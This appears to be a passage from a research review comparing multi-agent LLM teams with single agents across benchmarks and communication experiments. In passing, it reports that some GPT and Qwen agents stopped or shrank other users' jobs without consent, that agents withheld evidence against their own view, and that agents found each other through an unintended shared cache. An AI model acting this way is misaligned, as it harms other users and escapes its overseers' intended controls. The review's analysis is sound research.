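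In PlanCraft, teams that communicated did better than independent agents, but a single agent doing the whole task did best. Success was 0.170 for independent agents, 0.282 with an orchestrator, about 0.33 for peers, 0.346 for the hybrid and 0.568 for the single agent.

Terminal-Bench is the only benchmark where independent agents beat every other arrangement, but their lead over a single agent is tiny. Nine models each tried 20 tasks, so every arrangement made 180 attempts. Single agents succeeded 62 times, independent agents 63 times and teams with an orchestrator 50 times. The independent agents' 1.7% gain comes from one extra success. Teams with an orchestrator had 12 fewer successes than single agents, a larger difference, but if the 180 attempts were independent of one another, it would be only about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The safest reading is that the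 lack of communication did no visible harm on these tasks and an orchestrator brought no visible benefit.

Kim and colleagues also give each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1, with a threshold at about 0.40 above which teams are supposed to do worse. Finance Agent, where teams gained the most, scores 0.407, and PlanCraft, where they lost the most, scores 0.419, so the score barely separates the two. The score is also partly circular, because one of its three components is how much teams lost on the benchmark. Kim and colleagues conclude that the effect of using a team depends on whether the task can be split into independent parts. This fits both benchmarks, but they don't measure it separately from the results, so it is an explanation after the fact.

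### Error amplification

The study's most widely repeated figures are that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that an orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. In a January 2026 post for Google Research, Kim and colleagues described the measure as the rate at which one agent's mistake propagates to the final result. It is not a ratio of failure rates, though it is easy to misread as one. A single agent fails on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every time would fail only 1.87 times as often.

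The 17.2 and 4.4 come from an analysis of the tokens in execution traces. The ratio of task failure rates is much smaller, about 1.1 to 1.3 according to Kim and colleagues. The mean success rates in the first table give 0.630/0.534 = 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues also checked the agents' factual errors, which rose by 4.6% in independent teams and fell by 22.7% on average in teams that communicated. Teams that communicated did better on all of these measures, but the size of the difference varies widely, and only the ratio of failure rates indicates how much more often a user gets a wrong result.

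Banu derives a simple limit on that ratio. Suppose each of n workers fails with probability p, the same as one agent on its own task, and the joint result fails if any worker's part is wrong. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

P(team fails) ≤ p + p + … + p = np.

Dividing by p shows that the team fails at most n times as often as one agent, or three times with three workers. If p is 0.1 and the workers' errors are independent, the exact failure rate is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is 2.71 times the single-agent rate. If a reviewer catches half of the errors, the rate falls to 1 − 0.95³ = 0.143, or 1.43 times. The upper limit doesn't require independent errors. Copies of one model often make the same mistake, so the chance that at least one is wrong is smaller than in the example. Banu warns against putting 17.2 and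 4.4 into this formula, because they measure something else.

The Google post's phrase "errors cascaded" is also misleading when applied to independent agents. They can't pass errors to each other, only to the aggregator, which in this study didn't compare their outputs. Independent agents might have done better with an aggregator that ran tests or compared answers. The experiment therefore can't separate the harm of not communicating during the work from the harm of not checking the results at the end.

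Kim and colleagues also sorted errors into types. The rate of failing to use a fact established earlier was 24.1% among independent agents, 11.2% among peers and 8.3% with an orchestrator. The rates of logical contradiction were 16.8%, 11.5% and 9.1%, in the same order. These figures are better evidence that communication helps agents use each other's findings. But a team with an orchestrator still had about the same overall success as one agent, so on average the orchestrator only made up for the performance lost by splitting the job.

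Independent agents score 0% for "coordination failure", compared with 1.8% for an orchestrator, 3.2% for peers and 12.4% for the hybrid. The zero is by definition. Kim and colleagues count only misread messages, conflicts over who does what, and agents whose information is out of sync, and they treat a team without a coordination mechanism as unable to have such failures. Under Malone and Crowston's broader definition, the empty table in the library is a coordination failure even if no agent sent a message.

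### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues' main practical rule is that adding agents stops helping once one agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. They derived it from a regression, a formula fitted to the results of all the configurations. In the four-benchmark version, the effect of team size is proportional to

0.063 − 0.408 · P,

where P is one agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect changes from positive to negative at P = 0.063/0.408 = 0.154, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

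Some results fit the rule well. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 nano fixed 5% of the bugs alone and 35% with either an orchestrator or peers. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 70% alone and between 30% and 55% in the four kinds of team. Kim and colleagues report that the rule holds in 94% of the 16 model-benchmark pairs from the extension. The clear exception is GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, which went from 65% alone to 70% with peers.

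This check is weaker than it looks. The 94% fits the published scores if one agent is compared with the best of the four teams. Each score rests on 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. If the single agent scores low by chance, at least one of the four teams will probably beat it, and if it scores high by chance, probably none will. Part of the pattern would therefore appear even if the arrangement made no difference. But on average, one agent scored 34% on Terminal-Bench, well below the threshold, and three of the four kinds of team still did worse.

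The statistical support is also narrower than Kim and colleagues suggest. They applied two corrections to the six-benchmark regression. One allows for dependence among results from the same benchmark, since the 260 configurations come from only six. The other allows for testing 19 predictors at once, some of which will look important by luck. The only predictor that passes both is one agent's success rate taken by itself (p = 0.004 and 0.018).

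Kim and colleagues take this to confirm that teams help less when one agent is already good. But in the four-benchmark version, the coefficient of this predictor was positive, and they interpreted it as a sign of task difficulty, since teams also tend to do well on tasks that are easy for one agent. The term that directly tests the claim about teams combines one agent's success rate with the number of agents, and it isn't significant after either correction (p = 0.105 and 0.084). The idea remains plausible, partly because an agent that already succeeds 80% of the time has little room to improve, but the evidence doesn't establish a threshold at 45%.

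The regression predicts success rather poorly. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it explains 37% of the variation in held-out results, compared with 51% for the four-benchmark version. Error amplification isn't a reliable predictor either. Its combined effect with the number of tools was negative and significant in the first version (p = 0.007), but slightly positive and not significant in the second (p = 0.33), and no term that includes it is significant after correction for multiple tests. One reason may be that Kim and colleagues give each arrangement a single value for each coordination measure, including overhead and error amplification, and use that value for every benchmark. With only five arrangements, the effects of the different measures are hard to separate.

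They also report that the regression correctly predicts the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations left out of the fitting, but these came from the same benchmarks as the configurations used to fit it. When they applied it to three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted each time that the hybrid would do best. With each model, the orchestrator and peer exchange both did at least as well as the hybrid, and at least one of them did better. Independent agents slightly outperformed a single agent with two of the three models. Since all the models in the study have successors, the ranking of arrangements on any one benchmark may already be out of date.

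A smaller test on BrowseComp-Plus mixed strong and weak models in one team. In all three model families, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did slightly better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers, with success rates of 0.21 against 0.19 for OpenAI, 0.42 against 0.37 for Anthropic, and 0.23 against 0.18 for Google. Differences of two to five points on 100 tasks could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues also give two conflicting scores for the all-strong Anthropic team, 0.32 and 0.43, so it is unclear whether either mixed team beat it.

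### One agent with the same budget

Other researchers have held the budget equal more strictly, mostly on questions that agents answer without tools. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and each of five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Each question requires finding several facts in order, such as a person, their birthplace, and then something about that place. In the main team design, a planner splits the question into steps, each worker gets an equal share of the budget and passes its result on, and an aggregator writes the answer. The other four designs divide the question into parallel parts, give the agents different roles, have them debate, or choose the best of several separate answers.

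A single agent was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best at every budget except the smallest. With 100 thinking tokens, too few for useful reasoning, a single agent averaged 0.290 and a debate 0.370. With 500 tokens, a single agent averaged 0.390 and a debate 0.380. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception on one of the two question sets, where it scored 0.60 alone and 0.66 in either a debate or a sequential team. Tran and Kiela found that a Gemini model working alone tends to stop thinking well before it reaches the requested budget, while a team makes several calls and produces more visible reasoning. Setting equal budgets may therefore still favour teams of Gemini agents.

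Their explanation uses a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything one agent can see, and M the messages that a team passes on. Since the messages are made from C, they can't contain more information about the answer than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An ideal agent that sees C therefore does at least as well as one that sees only M. The argument assumes that a single agent can fit everything into its context and use all of it. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when this fails, for example because the context is long or full of irrelevant text, and a well-designed team filters it. Nor does the inequality rule out gains from spending more tokens or working in parallel.

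*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) develops a theory of when a team of agents with a fixed budget beats a single agent. It concludes that teams improve only if their messages preserve more information or their agents' errors coincide less often, and that simply adding agents is not enough. The theory's main link to real systems is Kim and colleagues' results, so it offers an explanation of those results but doesn't independently confirm them.

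A fair comparison also has to consider what one agent could do with more compute. It could answer the same question several times and take the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tests this by reanalysing a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues. Across 14 model-benchmark pairs, a single answer was correct 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%, but a vote among five separate answers, without debate, was correct 74.7% of the time.

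The vote also costs far less. If K agents debate for T rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers, where r is the share of an answer's total tokens that the model writes, as opposed to reads. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, this is 10 + 10 = 20 answers. The vote in Choi and colleagues' study used only five, and they were the same five answers that the agents gave before the debate began.

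This pattern is common in the nine studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited, including Kim and colleagues'. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did no better, or did worse, than repeated sampling. On average, teams were 4.2 percentage points worse than baselines that sampled repeatedly or had a matched budget.

In most of these tasks, every agent receives the same question and the same evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages then can't add any information about the answer. They can only be a way to use more computing power, and voting is usually a more efficient way. The two library agents, however, have different information, because only the server agent knows the name of the date field.

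Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested such a case with one openly available model, giving each agent only part of the evidence. The debating agents beat a cheaper group that didn't communicate, but they did worse than agents that received messages with mismatched content, and worse than guessing at random among the four possible answers. Even when agents have useful information to share, they may fail to use what they receive.

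## Experiments that add or remove communication

The cleanest way to measure the effect of messages is to run the same agents on the same job with and without a message channel. Several experiments from 2026 come close to this. In them, a channel helped agents that had to divide a scarce resource, and helped somewhat when two coding agents only had to agree on an interface. It made little or no difference when both had to change the same piece of code. Being able to read each other's code helped pairs of agents much more than messages alone.

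### Agents that share a budget, a queue or a calendar

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) study agents that act for different people but share a resource. They compare three arrangements: a team with one agent per user and no communication, the same team with a communication channel, and a single agent that serves everyone. They wrote 77 scenarios in four environments and tested up to five Claude, GPT and Qwen models, usually with 20 runs per scenario and arrangement. They call the single agent a coordinator, but it reads every request and does all the work itself, so it corresponds to this report's single-agent baseline, not to an orchestrator. They plan to release 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

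On average, teams did worse than the single agent in all four environments, and silent teams collapsed in two of them. In one of those two, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight token budget, and each asks an agent to run a set of jobs. Together, the jobs need far more tokens than the budget allows. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, and the budget is 100 million. Each agent learns from its own user how much that user's jobs matter. The score is the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best achievable value. Claude Opus 5 scored 7% as a silent team, 30% as a team with messages and 64% as a single agent. Sonnet 5 scored 2%, 12% and 32%. Messages therefore closed about 40% of the gap between the silent team and the single agent for Opus 5, and a third of it for Sonnet 5.

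Larger teams used the channel less and did less overall. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own that decides how to spend the budget. This raised the Claude teams' scores at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Teams of four and eight beat the single agent when the lead was told to rank jobs strictly by value. However, every lead was also told to spend tokens where they do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the single agent's request only ended with "Do your best for everyone". The lead's advantage over the single agent may come from these instructions.

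A second environment gives further evidence for this. Four users each want a bug fix merged into a program before a release deadline, but the shared test machines can't process all four in time. Teams with a channel delivered 81% (Opus 5) and 78% (Sonnet 5) of the best feasible value, compared with 92% and 93% for a single agent. The teams merged the more valuable of two fixes first in only 19% to 49% of pairs, whereas a random order would do so in half. In the hardest scenario, Opus 5 teams scored 65%. Adding a lead without guidance lowered this to 38%, but telling every agent the release manager's order of priority, without any lead, raised it to 97%. The 97% figure comes from only five runs, but it suggests that the agents mainly lacked a ranking, which a person could have written into their instructions beforehand.

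In the clinic environment, urgent patients contact a fully booked clinic, each through their own agent. To succeed, the agent must book the patient before a deadline and find a new time for the routine patient it displaces. Messaging brought no general benefit here. Silent teams matched or beat teams with messages for every model except GPT-5.6-terra, and Opus 5 did clearly better without messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%). But the silent agents could still read and write shared patient notes and see the shared calendar, which was apparently enough for exchanging facts.

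The clinic is also the study's best test of missing information. In half the scenarios, a patient gives all the relevant facts in one call, while in the other half the facts arrive over two to five calls, which may reach different agents. The table shows success rates for teams with messages and for a single agent.

| Model | Facts in one call: team | Facts in one call: single agent | Scattered facts: team | Scattered facts: single agent |
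|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.8% | 96.8% | 56.9% | 92.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 88.7% | 44.8% | 59.6% |
| Opus 5 | 71.1% | 83.3% | 70.2% | 84.6% |

Scattered information can explain why the gap for GPT-5.6-sol grows from 4 points to 36 more easily than conflicting goals can, because the users have the same kinds of goals in both halves. The gap for Opus 5 hardly changes, so its agents had some other difficulty. They often booked the urgent patient on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. When Paliskara and colleagues added three instructions, including one to offer only same-day visits, the Opus 5 teams' score across all the scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent scored 84.3% without those instructions.

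The performance of silent teams also collapsed in the personal assistant environment, where groups of users order food or book a trip together. One user makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent followed it about twice as often as a team with messages, and silent teams rarely did. A message doesn't help if it arrives after the order is placed. In 94% to 99% of the completed team runs, the agent that placed the order was sent the request at some point, but it had the request in its context when it ordered in only 47% to 67%.

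Paliskara and colleagues tested a fix, a software rule that blocks the order until the agent has read its messages, by rerunning team runs that had failed. With the rule, agents honoured the request in 73% of the Opus 5 reruns and 62% of the Sonnet 5 reruns, compared with 46% and 30% when nothing was changed. The rule therefore accounts for about 30 percentage points of the improvement, and luck for the rest. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference.

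The message channel uses many tokens. With Opus 5, a team with messages takes about 3.4 billion tokens to run the 74 scenarios once, which is more than half of the roughly 5.4 billion needed to run all the arrangements once.

The large gaps between teams and single agents come from both missing information and favouring one's own user, and the experiment mostly can't separate the two. An agent that keeps its user's minor job running may not know that another user's job is urgent, or it may know and still put its own user first. A single agent has all the information and no particular user to favour. Some models also acted directly against other users. In the budget environment, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. The comparison between silent teams and teams with messages is cleaner because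 the agents serve the same users in both.

### A search with few dependencies

Anthropic had agents search for security flaws, a task with no conflict between users and few dependencies between agents. It gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and a virtual machine each, and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic sent independent agents to search different sections of the code. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, while the group with the forum found 266 using 27 million.

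The group found more than twelve times as many flaws, but it also used about four times as many tokens. The independent agents used about 310,000 tokens per flaw and the group about 102,000, a threefold difference. The group could also search anywhere, while Anthropic had told the independent agents to focus on each project's core directories. Roughly half of the group's flaws were outside those directories. Counting only the flaws inside them, about 133, the group used about 203,000 tokens per flaw. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this measure.

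That calculation slightly understates the group's performance, because it counts tokens spent elsewhere as if they were spent finding the flaws in the core directories. But even a real advantage in those directories wouldn't show that the forum caused it. The group also had peer review, an arbiter and a free choice of where to search, and its members built their own tools and specialised in certain kinds of flaw. They might have specialised even without the forum. To isolate the forum's effect, the experiment would have needed a comparison group of 45 agents with the same freedom but no forum.

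Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, and Anthropic concludes that the methods are largely complementary. A small overlap is also what one would expect if the code contains many flaws and each search finds some of them at random. If the core directories contain N flaws, two random searches that find 21 and 133 of them will have about

21 × 133 / N

in common. This equals 12 when N is about 233. Under that assumption, two runs of the same method could overlap just as little, so it would take a second run of either method to tell whether the forum leads agents to different flaws.

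Agents with a forum coordinated less effectively once they had to build on each other's work. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a computer game over 12 hours, and measured the share of their proposed changes that ended up in the shared program. This share fell as the groups grew, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and merged most of what they wrote. All the groups had a forum, so the experiment can't isolate its effect, but it does show that agents that can communicate may still avoid dependencies instead of managing them.

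### Pairs of agents that edit one program

In CooperBench, Khatua and colleagues remove the communication channel but keep the dependencies. Each of the 652 tasks requires two compatible features whose code is likely to overlap. Either a single agent builds both, or two agents build one each. GPT-5 completed 315 tasks alone and 183 as a pair, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 307 alone and 168 as a pair. Across all five models, pairs succeeded 46% less often than single agents.

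The tasks are feasible for a pair. In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three. They also report that pairs of the best models failed about half of the tasks in which each agent could build its own feature when working alone.

When Khatua and colleagues removed the message tool, pairs of agents did no worse. The average success rate was 17.6% without messages and 17.1% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The effect depended on how the experimenters merged the two agents' code. They first tried an ordinary Git merge, which fails if both agents changed the same lines. If the result didn't pass the tests, they kept both versions of the conflicting lines, and if that failed too, a small language model tried to resolve the conflict.

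| Merge methods allowed | Success without messages | Success with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary merge only | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| Also keeping both versions | 16.9% | 16.0% |
| Also using the language model | 17.6% | 17.1% |

With an ordinary merge, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4%. With all three merge methods, the rate was 27.9% with or without messages. The agents had used messages largely to avoid editing the same lines, and a better merge tool achieves much the same result after they finish. The messages were therefore not worth the steps they took, which were as much as 20% of the total for some models. Neither the messages nor a better merge tool would fix the library's empty table, because that failure involves no conflicting lines.

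The prompt may have encouraged the agents to use the channel this way. Khatua and colleagues instructed the agents to prevent merge conflicts and to agree on exact file paths and line numbers. The prompt included no similar advice about agreeing on what the code should do, so a different prompt might have made the messages more useful.

A smaller test on 46 tasks varied the number of agents and let them exchange messages in every case. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Each extra agent adds a feature, so some decline is expected. If each agent succeeded independently with the same probability, the two-agent result would put that probability at √0.686, or about 0.83, and teams of three and four would succeed 57% and 47% of the time. The actual rates are lower, which suggests that each added agent also made the others' work harder to combine.

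An agent that can send messages also knows that another agent is there to receive them, and that knowledge might change how it works even if it never uses the channel. Mediratta and colleagues separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of communication by testing pairs that are unaware of each other, pairs that know about each other but can't communicate, and pairs that can communicate. They use complementary tasks, which require a shared interface, and contradictory tasks, in which both agents have to change the same code. In the contradictory tasks, a joint solution exists, but simply combining two correct solutions fails.

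The table gives their success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. It also gives the averages for three openly available models, each run in two harnesses, on 85 and 70 tasks. Pairs with checkpoints were told to announce each change and settle it with the other agent before continuing.

| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
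|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Aware, no channel | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Free messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| Messages at checkpoints | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |
| Messages, and each sees both requests | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Single agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |

The Opus 4.8 figures are too uncertain to show whether messages helped. On contradictory tasks, 13 of 50 aware pairs succeeded without a channel and 10 of 50 with free messages. The open models give a clearer result because they had more runs. Free messages gave them a small but consistent improvement over awareness alone, of 5 points on contradictory tasks and 8 on complementary ones. Opus 4.8 pairs with free messages used about 25% more tokens on contradictory tasks than aware pairs without a channel.

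Showing each agent the other's request made a far larger difference on contradictory tasks, raising success from 20% to 56% for Opus 4.8 and from 24% to 48% for the open models. Either agent could have shared this information by copying its own request into a message. The comparison is imperfect because agents that know both requests can also divide the work differently. In 15% of the conversations, one agent built both features and the other withdrew, so the pair effectively became a single agent.

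Running the agents one after the other, with the second starting from the first one's finished code, was about as effective and needed no messages. For Opus 4.8, this used 1.18 times as many tokens as a single agent, compared with 1.17 times for two unaware agents working in parallel.

### Shared records and direct messages

Mediratta and colleagues also compare delivering messages through the shared file and through separate inboxes. With checkpoints, Opus 4.8 succeeded on 22% of contradictory tasks with the file and 32% with inboxes, and on 71% and 77% of complementary tasks. Neither difference is statistically significant. The open models succeeded on 27% of contradictory tasks with the file and 28% with inboxes, and on 64% of complementary tasks with either. Where the messages are stored therefore seems to matter little, as long as the agents write the same kind of message.

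*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) points out that in most designs with messages, the sender chooses what arrives in the reader's context. A page agent that can open the server code doesn't depend on that choice, because it can read the work itself.

The CooperBench project tested both kinds of sharing with GPT-5.5 agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. CooperBench's *team harness ablation report* gives the results for 50 tasks:

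| Arrangement | Tasks passed out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Pair with messages only | 13 |
| Single agent | 24 |
| Pair with messages and a shared Git repository | 28 |
| Lead and member with a task list and a shared folder | 31 |
| The same team without the task list | 20 |
| The same team without the shared folder | 15 |

Adding a shared repository more than doubled the number of tasks that pairs passed. Removing the shared folder from the team with a lead agent halved its successes, even though the team kept its lead agent. An agent without access to the other agent's code can only read descriptions of it and can't test whether the two features work together.

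CooperBench (2026) retested three of these arrangements on almost the entire set of tasks, and the ranking changed. Pairs with a shared repository passed 51% of the tasks, a single agent 56% and the team with a lead 61%. Pairs had done slightly better than a single agent in the smaller test, but that was probably luck. They were only slightly faster, with a median of 3 minutes 26 seconds against 3 minutes 50 seconds for the single agent, which ran on a busier machine. The team with a lead took longest, at 4 minutes 23 seconds.

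Part of the team's advantage comes from how it combines the work. After the other agent has finished, the lead typically spends about two more minutes adding that agent's code to its own and rerunning the tests. Neither agent in a pair does this. If the pair's two versions conflict, the scoring program uses only the first agent's version, which usually lacks the second feature. The team and the pair therefore differ in whether an agent assembles the result, as well as in shared records and messages.

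Shared records, such as the clinic's patient notes, make it harder to set up a comparison team whose agents cannot communicate. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) studies agents that have no message tool but share a store, which the experimenters present as a convenience for each agent's own work. The paper also cites an incident in July 2026 in which agents found each other through a shared cache that nobody had intended as a channel. To remove communication, an experimenter has to check every place where one agent can write and another can read.

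### When a channel pays

The studies use different tasks and scores, but most of them include a silent team, a team with a channel and a single agent with all the information. If their scores are S, C and A, the share of the gap that the channel closes is

(C − S) / (A − S).

The table applies this to four of the comparisons. For Mediratta and colleagues, it uses the open models and treats the aware pairs as the silent team, so that the effect of awareness isn't counted as an effect of the channel.

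| Task | Silent | With messages | Single agent | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary code (Mediratta and colleagues) | 58% | 66% | 72% | 57% |
| Shared budget, Opus 5 (Paliskara and colleagues) | 7% | 30% | 64% | 40% |
| Contradictory code (Mediratta and colleagues) | 19% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| CooperBench, five models (Khatua and colleagues) | 17.6% | 17.1% | 31.9% | none |

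The channel did best when one agent held a short fact that the other needed and couldn't otherwise learn, such as the names in an interface or the urgency of another user's job. It did worst when two agents had to produce one piece of code that served both requests. A message can announce a change, but each agent still edits its own copy, and somebody has to design the joint version. The other two comparisons also fit this pattern. In the clinic, shared notes already carried the facts, and in the search for flaws, one agent rarely needed to know what another had found. Four comparisons can't establish a rule, but they are consistent with the earlier argument that a message is worth sending only if it changes what the recipient does.

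Even with a perfect channel, a team might not match the single agent's score, because a single agent never has to merge two versions and, in the budget environment, has no user of its own to favour. In the studies by Paliskara and Mediratta, teams with messages also used more tokens than silent ones, and neither study gave the silent teams the same number of tokens for extra work or testing. The extra tokens could therefore explain some of the gain credited to the channel. CooperBench limited all agents to 100 actions, and raising the limit didn't improve results, but its test without messages used models that are now several generations old.

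The researchers designed the tasks for pairs of coding agents to require coordination. Mediratta and colleagues kept a contradictory task only if its two separate reference solutions failed the joint tests when simply combined, and in CooperBench the reference solutions conflict in 77% of tasks. A developer who splits a program along its natural boundaries will probably see fewer conflicts, so both the harm from not communicating and the possible benefit of a communication channel should be smaller in ordinary work.

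## Why agents that exchange messages still fail to coordinate

A message helps only if it changes what its recipient does. Suppose the server agent has named the return date `due`. It has to recognize that the page agent needs this name and send it before the page agent has finished the table. The page agent then has to read the message, accept it as correct and change its own code. If any of these five steps fails, the member still sees an empty table.

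Let p₁ to p₅ be the chance that each step succeeds once the steps before it have succeeded. The chance that the whole update works is

p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄ · p₅.

If every step succeeds 90% of the time, the update works only 59% of the time. If agents notice what others need in only half of cases, and the other steps stay at 90%, the figure falls to 33%. A better channel can improve sending and reading, but even if it made both certain, the figure would rise only to 41%.

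### Messages that come too late or go unread

Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, gave five copies of one model the same eight hidden mathematical functions to learn. Each agent could choose up to eight inputs per function and see the outputs, so by pooling their results the five could have had up to 40 observations of each function. Their instructions mentioned a shared message board but not the other agents, and included no request to post.

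Only three of the 13 models gained much from the message board. Google's Gemini 4 Argon improved from 0.629 without it to 0.943 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always guessing zero scores 0.5. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gained about 0.11 and 0.10. Astra posted more messages than Argon, so message count doesn't explain the difference, but timing may. In one pair of runs on identical functions, the Astra agents didn't share results until they had used seven of their eight tries per function. The Argon agents asked each other early on to hold their tries, then divided up the inputs that were still worth testing.

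Claude Fable 5.1 agents posted about five messages per run and gained almost nothing. In most runs, each agent looked at the board while it was still empty, solved the problem alone and posted a summary at the end. When the agents had 16 or 32 tries per function, no other agent read any of these posts. The server agent would fail in the same way if it mentioned `due` only in its closing report.

These agents had no instruction to cooperate, so the result doesn't show that Fable would post late if someone asked it to share. The account of the timing also comes from the experimenters' close reading of a few runs. But agents with a shared job have the same problem. The personal assistants in *Worse Together* often placed an order before seeing a request that another agent had already sent.

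### Facts that only one agent holds

The hidden-profile task, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985, is a standard psychological test of whether a group notices and uses what only one member knows. The facts that everyone has favour the wrong option. Each member also has facts that nobody else has, and these favour the right option when combined. Nobody tells the members which of their facts are unique.

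Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, build such tasks around a hiring panel that chooses between two candidates. The right choice is the candidate with more findings in their favour. Their panels have five agents, but four are enough to show the problem. All four read a briefing with one finding for candidate A and three for candidate B. Each agent also has three private notes, two for A and one for B.

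| What each agent can see | Findings for A | Findings for B |
|---|---|---|
| The briefing and its own notes | 3 | 4 |
| The same, after every agent shares a note for B | 3 | 7 |
| The same, after every agent shares a note for A | 6 | 4 |
| All the evidence | 9 | 7 |

Every agent initially prefers B, so an immediate vote would be unanimous but wrong. If the agents share notes that support their current view, the case for B looks stronger. If each shares one note for A instead, all four can see that A is right after a single round. A single note for A isn't enough, because it only gives the other agents four notes for each option.

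Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models and found that those that reason before answering tended to share evidence for their own choice and withhold evidence against it. The older GPT-4o mini shared enough evidence more often, but was worse at using it.

Anthropic ran hidden-profile tasks in which groups of four Claude agents discussed a choice, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted between two options. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority voted for the best option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 agents, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models, although a single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Most models therefore did about as well as chance or worse after discussion, since four agents tossing coins would give the best option a majority 31% of the time (5/16), if a majority means at least three votes.

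The experiment doesn't separate agents that don't share a fact from agents that hear it and don't believe it. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) comes closer. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for one agent with all the facts. On 18 of the tasks, the experimenters then added everything each agent knew to its first message. Success rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents believed the facts and changed their answers once they saw them, so the groups had failed mainly because agents didn't share what they knew.

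Telling agents to share all information helped less than giving them a fixed procedure. In a test on three tasks, the instruction raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 23.3% to 46.7%. Under the procedure, each agent had two rounds in which to state one or two relevant facts and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summed up the strongest evidence and voted. On the 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1 to 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 72.7%, even though the agents weren't told that they had different information. The library's developer could similarly require each agent to post the names and formats it has chosen before it writes any code.

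People struggle with these tasks too. According to *Consilience*, a 2026 paper on hidden profiles, a 2012 meta-analysis found that human groups talk much more about what everyone knows than about what only one member knows. Adding agents or rounds doesn't by itself fix the problem, according to the same paper. Li and colleagues compared people with GPT-4.1 on three tasks. Discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people who had all the facts scored 60.4%, so discussion closed 54% of the gap. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts, so discussion closed 31% of its gap.

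Making agents trust each other more would help with some tasks but hurt with others. Anthropic points out that the listener in its lying-scout experiment had to doubt a source, whereas an agent in a hidden-profile task has to take a lone dissenter seriously. But Mythos 5 held up well in both tests, so a model can get better at judging when to trust.

### Debates that end in a shared mistake

In the last step, changing the plan, an agent may keep a plan it should change, or give up a correct answer because the other agents disagree.

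Agents can argue forcefully without changing course. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models, including versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 opinion questions. When the instructions told agents to be hostile, only 9.5% to 19.3% of replies expressed strong agreement. Yet in 92% to 97% of comparisons across all the debates, an agent finished with the option it had started with. Keeping a position isn't a mistake on opinion questions, which have no correct answer, but a developer who sees agents argue about field names still has to check the code.

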